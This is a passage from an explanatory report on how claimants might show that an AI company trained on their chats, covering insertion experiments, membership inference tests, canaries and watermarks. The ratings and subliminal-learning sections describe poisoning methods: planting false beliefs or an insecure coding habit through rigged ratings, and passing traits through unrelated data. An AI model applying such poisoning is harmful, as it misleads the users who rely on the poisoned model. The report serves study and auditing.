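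A company that fine-tunes a model on chats adds them late in training, which should help their effects last. The effects of earlier material can also survive post-training. Banaei and colleagues put both twins through the institute's full post-training and found that 89% of the average effect remained. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their sabotage would survive post-training, but further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar attack.

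### Learning an idea rather than a text

A claimant usually cares about an idea, which a model might learn without being able to repeat a sentence of the chat. Unusual ideas may affect a model more. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on each of 1,320 short texts separately, repeating the text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also began to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. The lower the probability a model gave the key word before training, the more the word spread to unrelated answers. It spread little if that probability was already above about one in a thousand.

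That is crude learning, since the model misused the word. Proper use seems to depend on variety in the training text. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared two ways of teaching facts to models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. Models that saw one sentence repeatedly scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. Models that saw restatements, questions and worked consequences could use a fact more flexibly. A long conversation in which a mathematician explains a lemma, answers questions about it and corrects mistakes has some of this variety.

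A few examples can also help a model learn a concept that is new to it. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), small models learned arithmetic with between 1 and 1,024 examples containing the number zero. Their accuracy on new problems with zero rose quickly with the number of examples, and a model already trained on language needed fewer. Today's chatbots have learned far more mathematics, so they might pick up a new technique from even fewer examples, though this experiment can't show that.

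Other results are less favourable to claimants. Wei and colleagues found that a single copy of a test question could improve a model's accuracy on that question, but even many copies rarely helped with other questions of the same kind, because the models had learned answers rather than a method. The effect also depends on wording. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the typesetting source of a paper and tested on the text of its PDF, only a third of the effect carried over, by a rough estimate.

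### Influence through ratings

Someone who only writes prompts and rates the answers can also change a model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who wanted to plant a false belief in an open model with 7 billion weights. The user got the model to produce both true and false statements about an invented animal, the "wag", and approved of the false ones. The team then trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from this user. In multiple-choice tests, the rate at which the model chose the false description rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the style of prompt.

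When the team asked what a wag was, the model went back to its old answer. It gave false answers in 16% of replies only after a run in which 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were planted. An insecure coding habit was much easier to plant, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after the original 200 ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already knows is easier than adding a new concept. If so, ratings are unlikely to teach a model a new lemma, but they might make it favour one known proof strategy over another. Thom's question about why OpenAI's model took the expander route concerns such a choice.

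The result also depends on how much weight the training method gives to each rating. Hillel and colleagues repeated the wag experiment with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model then chose the false answer only about 11% of the time in multiple-choice tests and 5% of the time in open answers. Planted ratings still had a large effect when mixed with many ordinary ones. In a test with fake financial news, 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false story 73% of the time, up from 34% before any planting. A real company collects far more ratings than that and may filter out suspicious ones. A claimant who rated three answers in good faith is also in a very different position from someone who planted 100 ratings.

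### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Derived data, such as synthetic training text, might carry some of a claimant's influence even when a search of it for the claimant's idea finds nothing. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from text with no visible connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. A "teacher" model told to love cats continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes everything except the numbers. A "student" model then trains on these lists and sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal.

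So far the effect looks fragile. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save computing power, but not when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or vanished when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. A company's own models may be more closely related, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

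A model can also pick up a trait from another model's scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of numbers or invented syllables, and trained them using only the scores from a judge model that had a favourite animal. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the writing model's preference moved towards the judge's animal. The training method compares eight attempts at the same prompt and rewards the higher-scoring ones, so even a slight bias can matter if it changes their order. The transfer stopped when Kim and Choi removed the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourites.

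The shifts were small, however. A typical shift changed the relative odds of two animal names by about 7%, and in several of the 17 set-ups the writer's actual answers did not measurably change. By analogy, a reward model that had learned from a user's ratings might pass on a slight preference for certain arguments. A preference between two animals contains far less information than a proof, and none of these experiments passed on anything as complex as a proof.

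### The missing experiment

Most of these experiments used data designed to have an effect. Souly and colleagues taught the model one response hundreds of times, Hillel and colleagues studied a user who was trying to mislead the model, and Sun and colleagues repeated each text at least 20 times in quick succession. In an ordinary research chat, the decisive idea may appear only once, after pages of failed attempts, and the company may filter the chat out. Banaei and colleagues used ordinary documents but measured how well the model predicted the text, not whether it could use the text to solve new problems. However, the models whose sizes are known have at most 13 billion weights, and larger models may well learn more from a single conversation.

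Comparing models trained with and without real expert conversations would come much closer to the question in dispute. A few hundred researchers could agree to share chats about unpublished results, and each could write problems that are much easier to solve with their key idea. The experimenters would pair researchers from the same field and flip a coin to decide whose chats to include. They would also need to process the chats as a company does, with the same filters, ratings and synthetic data, and repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. Separate training runs could test each route by which chats might affect the model.

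Specialists who did not know which model had written an answer would then check it for the key idea. Comparing each researcher whose chats were included with a partner whose chats were left out would separate the effect of the researcher's own chats from general improvement in the field. If an idea appeared in 1 of every 1,000 answers without the chats and 10 of every 1,000 with them, about 1,100 answers from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those two models. The experiment would measure how much more often a model produces an idea after training on the chats of the idea's author, which is the number missing from the argument from resemblance.

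These experiments need not be prohibitively expensive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports many insertion experiments run within a single pre-training run of a model with about a billion weights. Wei and colleagues found that different kinds of inserted text barely interfered with one another, which suggests that many researchers' chats could share a run. Academics could do this with an open model and volunteers, but only the companies could do it with models as large as those in the three disputes. The companies could skip one of the two training runs by using a model they had already released as the twin.

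## Statistical tests of whether text was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical test that can be used to guess, from a model's behaviour, whether given data was in its training set. It does not test whether the data influenced the model. Researchers who insert texts into a training set know which ones the model was trained on, but a claimant has only their chats and the finished model.

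### The guessing game and its scores

Researchers define the task as a game. One player flips a coin to decide whether to include a given text in a model's training data. The other player receives the model and the text, and guesses whether the text was included.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the method for classifiers, models that sort records into categories. They built their target models with commercial services from Google and Amazon, and could see only the probability each target assigned to each category. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data they had chosen themselves. They then trained another model to distinguish a shadow model's outputs on its training records from its outputs on other records, and applied it to the target. With 10,000 retail records in the training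 set, the median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's. Such targets are fairly easy to attack because a model can fit a small training set very closely.

The basic score for language models is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, given the text before it. A loss of 3.0 means that a typical token got a probability of about 5%. The simplest test flags any text whose loss is below some threshold. It often fails because some text, such as a nursery rhyme, has a low loss in any model, and other text, such as a page of new algebra, may have a high loss even after the model has trained on it.

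Some scores try to correct for how easy a text is to predict, using only the text and the target model. One divides the model's loss by the text's compressed size. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens. It is better to compare the target model with a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the text. If both give the text a high probability, it is probably just easy to predict.

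The likelihood-ratio test, LiRA, uses many reference models. The tester might train 128 of them, each on a random half of a large collection, so that any given text is in the training sets of about 64. This gives two groups of losses for the text, one from models that trained on it and one from models that did not. The tester then calculates:

likelihood ratio = probability of the target's loss in the first group ÷ its probability in the second

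Suppose the average loss is 2.98 for models trained with the text and 3.00 for models trained without it, and losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the target model's loss is 2.97, that result is about 2.7 times as likely if the model was trained with the text as if it wasn't. For a claimant who had a 10% chance of being right before the test, the result raises that chance to 23%.

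### Why the early results on language models were misleading

To measure a test's error rates, researchers need texts they know were in the training set (members) and texts they know were not (non-members). Companies rarely publish their training sets, so many researchers used dates instead. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members.

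Tests scored well on such benchmarks, but the member and non-member texts also differed in subject and style. For example, an article that mentions a referendum in February 2023 is obviously a non-member for a model whose data ends in 2022. In 2024, Das, Zhang and Tramèr used simple classifiers to sort the texts without querying the model. On several published benchmarks, these classifiers did better than the best reported membership tests, as Banaei and colleagues note.

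Duan, Suri and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They ran the tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a held-out part. The training texts and held-out texts came from the same sources, and the tests barely beat guessing. A likely reason is that the models had trained on most texts only once or a few times.

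Meeus and colleagues (2024) still used dates to separate the two groups of texts, but tried to narrow the time gap between them. They compared research papers from the month before an open model's data cut-off with papers from the month after, and simple classifiers could no longer tell the groups apart. But a cut-off gives only the date of the newest data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that if the developer had collected its research papers much earlier, none of the papers from the month before the cut-off would be in the training set.

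An experiment on OpenAI's models shows how much the choice of texts can matter. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave a model the first half of a text and asked it for 50 continuations. They measured how much of the real second half appeared in the continuations as matching runs of words. They report results as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

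GPT-4o scored 0.83 when the test compared old and new Wikipedia articles, and 0.55 when it compared old and new versions of the same articles. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that recent models are more resistant to such tests, and an older model, GPT-3.5 Instruct, did score about 0.65 on both benchmarks. But the 0.83 was probably due in large part to differences between the articles, so a claimant should expect a score closer to 0.55.

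### How well the tests work on a single text

Weak results could mean either that the tests were poor or that there was little to find. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before, training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but with a normal amount of data and one pass over it, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Adding reference models helped less and less, and doubling them from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by 0.2%.

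Repetition made more difference. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

Banaei and colleagues came closer to finding the upper limit of detection. They had a nearly ideal reference model, a twin that differed from their own model only in the inserted documents. At a 1% false positive rate, comparing the two models' losses detected only 3.8% of the documents inserted once. A refined score detected 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4%, but no claimant has such a twin. Scores that used no reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Most documents became detectable only after four to eight copies were inserted.

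Fine-tuning is easier to detect, because companies often fine-tune on a much smaller dataset and go through it several times. Training raises the probability of the correct next token, most strongly where that probability was low. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, therefore score a text using only the tokens that the fine-tuned model still gets wrong. The score is the sum of the rises in those tokens' log-probabilities since before fine-tuning, divided by the sum of the falls.

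In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, three times on the same 10,000 short encyclopedia passages. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their test detected 14.0% of these passages, compared with 1.8% for the best earlier test. With a 7-billion-weight model and news articles, it detected 98.1%.

That last result fell to 4.3% when Ilić and colleagues trained a small add-on instead of all the weights. They did not test pre-training, where they expect a much weaker signal. This kind of test could be powerful if a company fine-tuned all of a model's weights on users' chats in several passes, but an outsider does not know whether the company did that.

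An outsider usually couldn't run these tests. The loss, the compression score, Min-K%, LiRA and the fine-tuning score all need the probability of every token in the claimant's text, but chatbots such as ChatGPT return only their answers. The fine-tuning score also needs the model as it was before fine-tuning, which companies with closed models do not release. Hallinan and colleagues' word-overlap test, which scored 0.55 on GPT-4o, needs only answers, so a claimant could run it from an ordinary account with memory and web search switched off.

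### Combining a user's texts

A claimant usually needs to show only that the company trained on some of their chats, not on a particular one, and weak evidence from many texts can add up. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models, but only when the tester combines many documents.

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues adapted to language models in 2024, tests whether a collection of texts was in the training data. The tester calculates several membership scores, which are measures of how likely a text is to have been in the training data, for each text in the suspect collection and in a similar collection that the developer could not have used. A statistical test then checks whether the scores differ between the two collections. The comparison collection must contain exactly the same kind of text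 as the suspect one. Maini and colleagues used 1,000 texts.

Banaei and colleagues tested for training with pairs of similar documents, one included in the training data and one left out. With an ideal reference model, they needed 13 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training at a false positive rate of 5%. They needed 14 pairs when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the public version from before the final training stage. By the usual approximation, reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would take roughly 30 pairs with the ideal reference and about 200 with the public one, and many regular users have that many chats.

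The other half of each pair is hard to find. Thom's account might provide a close match, because he switched off model training on 29 June. If OpenAI respected the setting, it did not train on his later chats, which have the same author and subject as the earlier ones. The match isn't perfect, since later chats build on earlier ones and an ongoing project changes direction. Temporary chats could also be used for comparison, although people probably choose that mode for different kinds of conversation. In either case, OpenAI would have to run the test or provide the token probabilities.

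User inference tests whether a company trained on anything by a certain person, even if the tester has none of the texts the company used. Kandpal and colleagues (2024) measured how much better a model predicted the person's other texts after fine-tuning than before, and averaged the improvement across those texts. This method suits a claimant who has deleted some chats, or whose chats the company rewrote before training.

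Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, improved how such a test combines texts. They calculate how much fine-tuning improved the model's fit to each of the user's texts, then check how often texts by people known to be outside the training set improved at least as much. The rarer this is, the higher the text scores, up to a cap that keeps one extreme result from deciding the outcome. They average the text scores for each user and rank the user's average against those of a separate group of outsiders.

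The test still caught only a small share of users. It was tested on a model with 125 million weights, fine-tuned on Reddit comments, news sites, company emails or programmers' comments. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, it caught between 8.8% and 14.1% of the people or sites whose texts were in the training data, only about 1.6 to 2.9 times the rate at which it flagged those whose texts were not.

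The size of the comparison group also limits how strong a result can be. The test's p-value is the probability of ranking that high by chance, and it equals the user's rank divided by the number of people ranked. Liu and colleagues used 59 outsiders for three of their four datasets, so the lowest possible p-value, for a user in first place, was 1/60, or 1.7%. A p-value of 0.1% would require at least 999 outsiders.

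These outsiders must also be exchangeable with the claimant, meaning that if the company did not train on the claimant's texts, the claimant should be no more likely to rank first than anyone else in the group. Comparing a specialist in fluid equations with ordinary users would violate this condition. Banaei and colleagues' model improved even on research papers left out of its training, so a model trained on other specialists' chats would probably improve on this specialist's chats too. The claimant could then rank first without having contributed anything. A fair comparison group would be other fluid specialists who had opted out.

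### The argument that such tests cannot prove use

Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership test, however good, can prove that a company trained a large commercial model on ordinary data. The argument has four premises:

1. To convince a judge, the claimant must show that the model would be unlikely to behave as it does if the company had not trained on the data. In other words, the test must have a low false positive rate.
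2. That rate is a probability over all the models that the company's procedure might have produced without the data. The finished model is only one such model at most.
3. An outsider cannot train others for comparison, because they do not know the rest of the training set or the exact procedure, and could not afford it if they did.
4. No substitute for these models gives a reliable estimate of the rate.

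An outsider therefore cannot show that the rate is low. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because researchers have proposed several substitutes.

The most common way to estimate a test's false positive rate is to run it on other texts that the company could not have used. These often differ from the disputed text in date or style, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the method fails even when they don't. In their example, half of all models not trained on the disputed text have a loss of 0 on it, and the other half have a loss of 1. Every other unused text has a loss of 1 in every model. A test that identifies a text as training data when its loss is below 0.5 would never flag the comparison texts, so its false positive rate would appear to be zero, even though the real rate for the disputed text is 50%.

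Another substitute is an author's unpublished drafts. If the model gives a higher probability to the published version than to the drafts, that suggests the company trained on it. But the published version could also get a higher probability because it is usually more polished, or because its publication changed what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that trained on none of the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it would have learned the name from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites.

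This last objection is weaker for private chats. Nobody reviews or quotes a conversation that only its author and the company have seen, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to a claimant who told nobody else about an idea. It does apply if the claimant gave a talk, circulated a preprint or had a co-author who also used the chatbot.

The third premise applies only to outsiders, since the company could retrain the model, or at least repeat the last stage of training, without the disputed data. It could then measure a test's false positive rate, but the test might still miss much of the data that was used in training. Banaei and colleagues could compare their model with one trained without the documents they had inserted, and they still missed at least two thirds of those inserted only once.

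The first premise sets a higher standard than civil law does, since a civil claimant only has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. A court could therefore accept a test with a fairly high false positive rate, but it would still need to know roughly what that rate is. In the invented example, the rate appeared to be zero but was actually 50%.

Liu and colleagues' test guarantees a false positive rate, but only on average over exchangeable users. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to know how many of a thousand flagged accounts are mistakes. It is less useful to a single claimant, whose writing may be unusual in ways the comparison group does not reflect. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise criticizes the usual error rates because they are averages and guarantee nothing about an individual finding.

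### Random strings that were already in the data

Zhang and colleagues themselves prove an exception to the argument. Suppose someone drew a string at random from N equally likely alternatives and put it in a text, and the draw had no effect on anything else in the training set. If the company did not train on the text, the chance that the real string is among the k strings to which the model assigns the highest probability is at most k/N. This bound holds for any model, so nobody needs to train a second one. A claimant can plant such a string in advance, and watermarks and word-for-word extraction can also give sound evidence.

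Users can't add test strings to old chats, but some chats may already contain suitable ones. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use random-looking strings that people post for ordinary reasons, such as shortened web links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes, which are fixed-length codes that software uses to identify a file. Because the rules for producing these strings are public, a tester can generate as many alternatives as needed and see where the real one ranks among them.

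The team took sets of 100 such identifiers, generated 127 alternatives for each, and tested four open models with known training data and 2.8 billion to 12 billion weights. The p-value was below 0.01 in all 31 tests on data the models had trained on, and above 0.01 in all seven tests on other data.

Seven tests without a false alarm are weak evidence, since a method with a false positive rate of 30% could easily produce the same result. The k/N argument is a better reason to trust the method, and it holds as long as the alternatives really are equally likely. False positives appeared when Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated alternatives that did not quite match the real strings, for example in capitalization.

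For the largest model and identifiers from a question-and-answer site, the combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001. This result needs explaining, because none of the six individual scores had an AUC above 0.51, and all six did slightly worse than they did on data the model had never seen. A combined test can detect a pattern that the individual scores miss, but an independent replication would be useful.

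Natural identifiers answer the impossibility argument only for texts that contain them. They would help programmers more than mathematicians, because hashes are more common in chats about code than in chats about mathematics. If a hash also appears in a public code repository, a positive result shows only that the model trained on at least one source containing it, which may not be the user's conversation. The test also requires token probabilities.

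Rossi and colleagues turned school maths problems into templates, filled in new random numbers, and fine-tuned a small model on 100 of the resulting problems. They detected the training with a p-value of about two in a million. A claimant who had pasted randomly generated test cases into a chat could try the same approach. Numbers chosen to make the algebra easy would not work, because other people might choose them too.

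### False alarms on similar texts

Membership tests have particular trouble distinguishing training text from similar text that was not in the training set. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which an auditor presents a list of images and a test with a low false positive rate. The accused company then finds or makes similar images that were certainly not in the training set and asks the judge to run the test on them.

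Rezaei and Liu tried this on five tests and several image classifiers. The false positive rate on the similar images was often hundreds of times higher than the auditor's figure, and in a few cases thousands. The tests detected the kind of image the model had learned, but not which images it had learned from. Rezaei and Liu compare this with DNA evidence, where experts calculate the chance of a random match within the relevant population.

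These multiples are not a reliable guide to language models, which train on far more data and usually train on each item fewer times, but the same problem probably exists for text. If Thom pasted a passage from a draft of his 2019 paper into ChatGPT, a model trained on the published paper but not on his chat would still predict the passage unusually well. Training on a co-author's chats could have the same effect.

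Chats also contain the chatbot's replies. A later model from the same company probably writes similarly, so it would give those replies a high probability whether or not it had trained on them. A tester should therefore score only what the user typed, leaving out anything pasted from the replies.

### Ten thousand claimants

Suppose 10,000 people claim that a company trained a model on their chats, and 100 of them are right. Ilić and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 are a true positive rate of 14% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A test with those rates would correctly flag 14 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 9,900. About 59% of the positive results would be correct, and the test would miss 86 people whose claims are true.

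The table applies other published rates to the same 10,000 claimants. Those rates come from different models and tasks, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but does not rank the tests.

| Test and setting | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False accusations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and colleagues, 7-billion-weight model, all weights fine-tuned | 98.1% | 0.1% | 98 | 10 | 91% |
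| Ilić and colleagues, GPT-2, all weights fine-tuned | 14.0% | 0.1% | 14 | 10 | 59% |
| Best earlier test, same GPT-2 model | 1.8% | 0.1% | 2 | 10 | 15% |
| Banaei and colleagues, one document seen once, ideal reference | 3.8% | 1% | 4 | 99 | 4% |
| Liu and colleagues, news sites | 14.1% | 4.9% | 14 | 481 | 3% |

If 10% of the claims were true, the GPT-2 figures would give 140 correct flags and 9 false ones, so a positive result would be right 94% of the time. Only the company could know how many claims are true.

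Claimants also come forward because a model's output resembles their work, and membership tests are most likely to give false positives on texts that resemble something in the training set. If this resemblance raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, there would be 99 false positives for every 14 true positives.

Someone handling many claims could limit the share of false accusations directly. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* both propose this for training data. The standard procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, requires stronger evidence for each claim as the number of claims grows. Accepting 14 of 10,000 claims while keeping the expected share of false ones among those accepted to 10% would require a p-value of at most 0.00014 for each. A ranking test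 like Liu and colleagues' could produce a p-value that low only with more than 7,000 comparison users whose chats the company had certainly left out of training. A large AI company could probably find that many among the people who have opted out, but a claimant could not.

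## Planted markers and verbatim reproduction

A claimant can test whether a company trained a model on their chats by planting a random string, called a canary, in them. Suppose the claimant generates 1,000 random strings of the same length, draws one at random, and types it into several chats. When the company's next model comes out, they measure how well it predicts each of the 1,000. The results for the 999 unused strings give an estimate of how well the model would have predicted the canary if the company had left it out of training, a comparison the claimant can't make for ordinary chats.

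### Why the error rate is known

The k/N bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for randomly drawn strings applies here. If a model did not learn from the canary, the draw had nothing to do with the model, so each of the 1,000 strings is equally likely to be the real canary. When the strings are ranked by loss, lowest first, the chance that the canary is in the first k places is therefore at most k/1,000. The p-value is the canary's rank divided by 1,000, so twelfth place gives 1.2%.

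The proof requires that all the strings were equally likely to be drawn. This excludes a string the claimant made up, because people favor some letters and digits over others, and a model may assign them higher probability too. The proof also requires that the draw affected nothing else in the training set, so the claimant must not also save the canary anywhere public. As with other tests, memory must be switched off.

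Testing for a canary can spoil it for later use, because typing it into a personal account again may add it to the next model's training set. An API account is safer because OpenAI does not train on API content by default, but the tester has to trust that policy while checking whether OpenAI keeps another of its promises.

A judge would also want proof that the draw was random. A dishonest claimant could test 1,000 strings on the current model, plant the one it rates most probable, and expect that string to rank high on the next model, which probably assigns similar probabilities. A lawyer or notary could prevent this by making the draw and keeping the list sealed. The exported chat history would show when the claimant planted the canary.

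If the canary ranks first, that is strong evidence that the training data included the chats containing it or data derived from them. It isn't evidence about the user's other chats, which the company may have filtered out, so the best place for a canary is in the same message as the idea. Even then, the ranking can't show that the idea changed how the model behaves.

### Several markers, models and attempts

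If a tester plants a different canary in each of ten accounts and the company uses none of them, the chance that at least one ranks first among its 1,000 strings is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Two first places would be much stronger evidence than one, since this would happen by luck in only about one in 22,000 such studies.

Testing one canary on ten models also raises the chance of a false alarm to as much as 1%. The chance may be lower, because related models tend to rank strings similarly. The same 1% limit applies if a tester tries ten prompts or ten scoring methods and reports the best result. Choosing one model, one prompt and one scoring method in advance avoids the problem.

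Counting first places ignores canaries that did well without winning. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *RepoMark*, add up the ranks instead. If the company used none of n canaries, and each has m equally likely versions, every rank from 1 to m is equally likely and

average sum of ranks = n(m + 1) ÷ 2

With ten canaries and 100 versions of each, the sum of the ranks averages 505 by chance. A sum of 300 means an average rank of 30, which would be unremarkable for a single canary, but a sum that low or lower would occur by chance only about 1.2% of the time.

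The tester could also put the same canary in all ten accounts. That gives only one test, but the canary may appear ten times as often in the training data, and models usually need many repetitions to memorize a string.

### How much repetition a model needs

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added one random string to the end of every document in a collection, as a publisher might before putting its articles online. They trained small models on text that included these documents, then compared the loss on the added string with the loss on unused random strings. The test became stronger as they marked more documents, though it improved little beyond about 200. Longer strings also helped, because averaging the loss over more characters makes the unused strings score more alike, so the added one stands out.

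Adding other training text weakened the effect, but less so in larger models. With 256 marked documents, a model with 70 million weights predicted the string less well as the rest of the training data grew, while a model with 410 million weights predicted it almost as well as before.

The team then tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, using hashes from a question-and-answer site as ready-made canaries. The test worked reliably for hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data. One 128-character hash occurred only 12 times and still scored about ten standard deviations better than unused strings, but two long hashes repeated many times within a single document gave weak results. A canary would therefore work better spread over many of a user's chats than pasted repeatedly into one.

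Meeus, Shilov and colleagues had less success in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). They put made-up passages into 7,500 out-of-copyright books and worked with a team training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens. The team trained the model on the marked books twice. The table shows the AUC of the best test for distinguishing planted passages from similar unused ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

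| Length of passage | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long passages with very many copies were clearly detectable. Among those, the most surprising scored about 0.8 and the least surprising about 0.65.

BLOOM has 135 times as many weights as this model and was trained on about an eighth as much text, which probably explains most of the difference. Meeus and colleagues also put all the copies of a passage in one book, where repetition seems to help less. Today's leading chatbots use very large models trained on very large amounts of text, so neither result shows how many copies they would need.

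A thousand copies of a 100-token passage come to 100,000 tokens, a quarter of what the mathematician in the earlier example typed and read in a year. Few people would fill a quarter of their research chats with nonsense, and a company might notice if they did.

### Markers that read like ordinary text

A marker can instead be a choice between different wordings of the same text. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, had a language model reword each text several times. Each version had its own secret key, which pushed the model towards a different random selection of words. A text's author publishes one version of each text and keeps the rest private, then checks whether a suspect model predicts the published versions better than the private ones.

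For each text, the test takes the difference between the model's perplexity on the published version and its average perplexity on the private versions. Perplexity is a measure of surprise calculated from the loss. The test statistic is

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of texts)

A strongly negative t means that the model finds the published versions consistently less surprising.

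The team further trained a model with a billion weights on 6.7 billion tokens, including four sets of reworded exam questions. The model saw each question once, and each set made up less than 0.001% of the text. The team's test gave p-values from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 150,000, while ordinary membership tests did no better than guessing. In another experiment, the test gave a p-value far below one in a billion for 500 reworded paper abstracts. It gave no significant results for similar texts that the model had not trained on.

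These p-values depend on how the author chooses what to publish. If the author makes a separate random choice for every text, a model that happens to assign higher probability to certain words won't consistently favor the published versions. But if one key is used for the whole collection, the model might favor that key's words throughout, and with many texts this one coincidence would look like overwhelming evidence. The method allows a different key for each text, which a claimant should use to get a sound error rate.

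A user could apply the method to chats by having a program choose at random between two wordings of each message. The messages would look natural and need no repetition. The method may still be too weak, because the 500 abstracts made up about one token in 31,000 of the training text, while the mathematician's chats make up one in 38 million. Rewording can also introduce mistakes, and even a small change can make a proof wrong. Authors judged 28 of 40 reworded abstracts acceptable or better, but wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one.

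Programmers have an easier option because the name of a local variable doesn't affect what a program does. For each variable it marks, RepoMark picks one of 100 plausible names at random. It then tests a model by summing the ranks of the chosen names. Qu and colleagues marked 1% of the projects in large collections of public code and trained three models, with 1.5 to 6 billion weights, for two passes over the data. With the false positive rate limited to 5%, the test detected 92% to 99% of the marked projects in the main collection.

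A typical project with ten files contains about 30 marks. Random ranks would average 50.5, and an average of about 42 is enough to flag the project. Qu and colleagues detected 74% of projects of this size and all those with at least 50 files. When they simulated a company that renamed every likely variable before training, the test still detected 66% to 71%. The renaming also made the trained model worse at programming, so a company would have a reason not to do it.

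These models were trained only on code, and a general chatbot's training data would include far more text, which would dilute the marks. Even so, this may be the most practical kind of marker for people who use coding tools such as Codex. Qu and colleagues tested only Python, but mathematicians could try it in Lean, where many variable names in a proof are also arbitrary.

Newer work combines randomness with natural language. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses a model to write unique passages that resemble the training data, which in this case is company emails. A setting controls how unusual the passages are, with strings of random tokens at the extreme. The paper recommends planting the passages in the training run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model people will use. A company or its auditor could do that, but a user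 can't, because users don't choose which chats go into the run.

### Ratings, and the missing test of an opt-out

If a company uses chats mainly to learn which answers people like, a random string planted in them may leave no trace in the model. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, designed a marker for this kind of training and tested it on their own small models. They simulated an auditor who uploads documents containing a random code, asks the chatbot to include an odd string whenever the code appears, and rates answers higher when they include it. If the company trains on the documents together with the ratings, its model should become slightly more likely to produce the odd string when the code appears.

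For each of two tasks, the team trained 50 models with the documents and 50 without them. They planted the marker in 1% of the examples. At a false positive rate of 10%, the test detected 67% of the models trained with the documents for question answering and 60% of those for meeting summaries. The reward model learned the link between code and string well, but only about a fifth of the effect reached the chatbot. The effect almost disappeared when markers were in 0.1% of the examples. Detection with an ordinary random string was no better than chance.

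One determined person could supply 1% of a small set of ratings. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, used about 31,000 examples at this stage, so 1% would be 310. If a company draws on feedback from hundreds of millions of users, that volume could easily dilute one person's marker below the detectable level.

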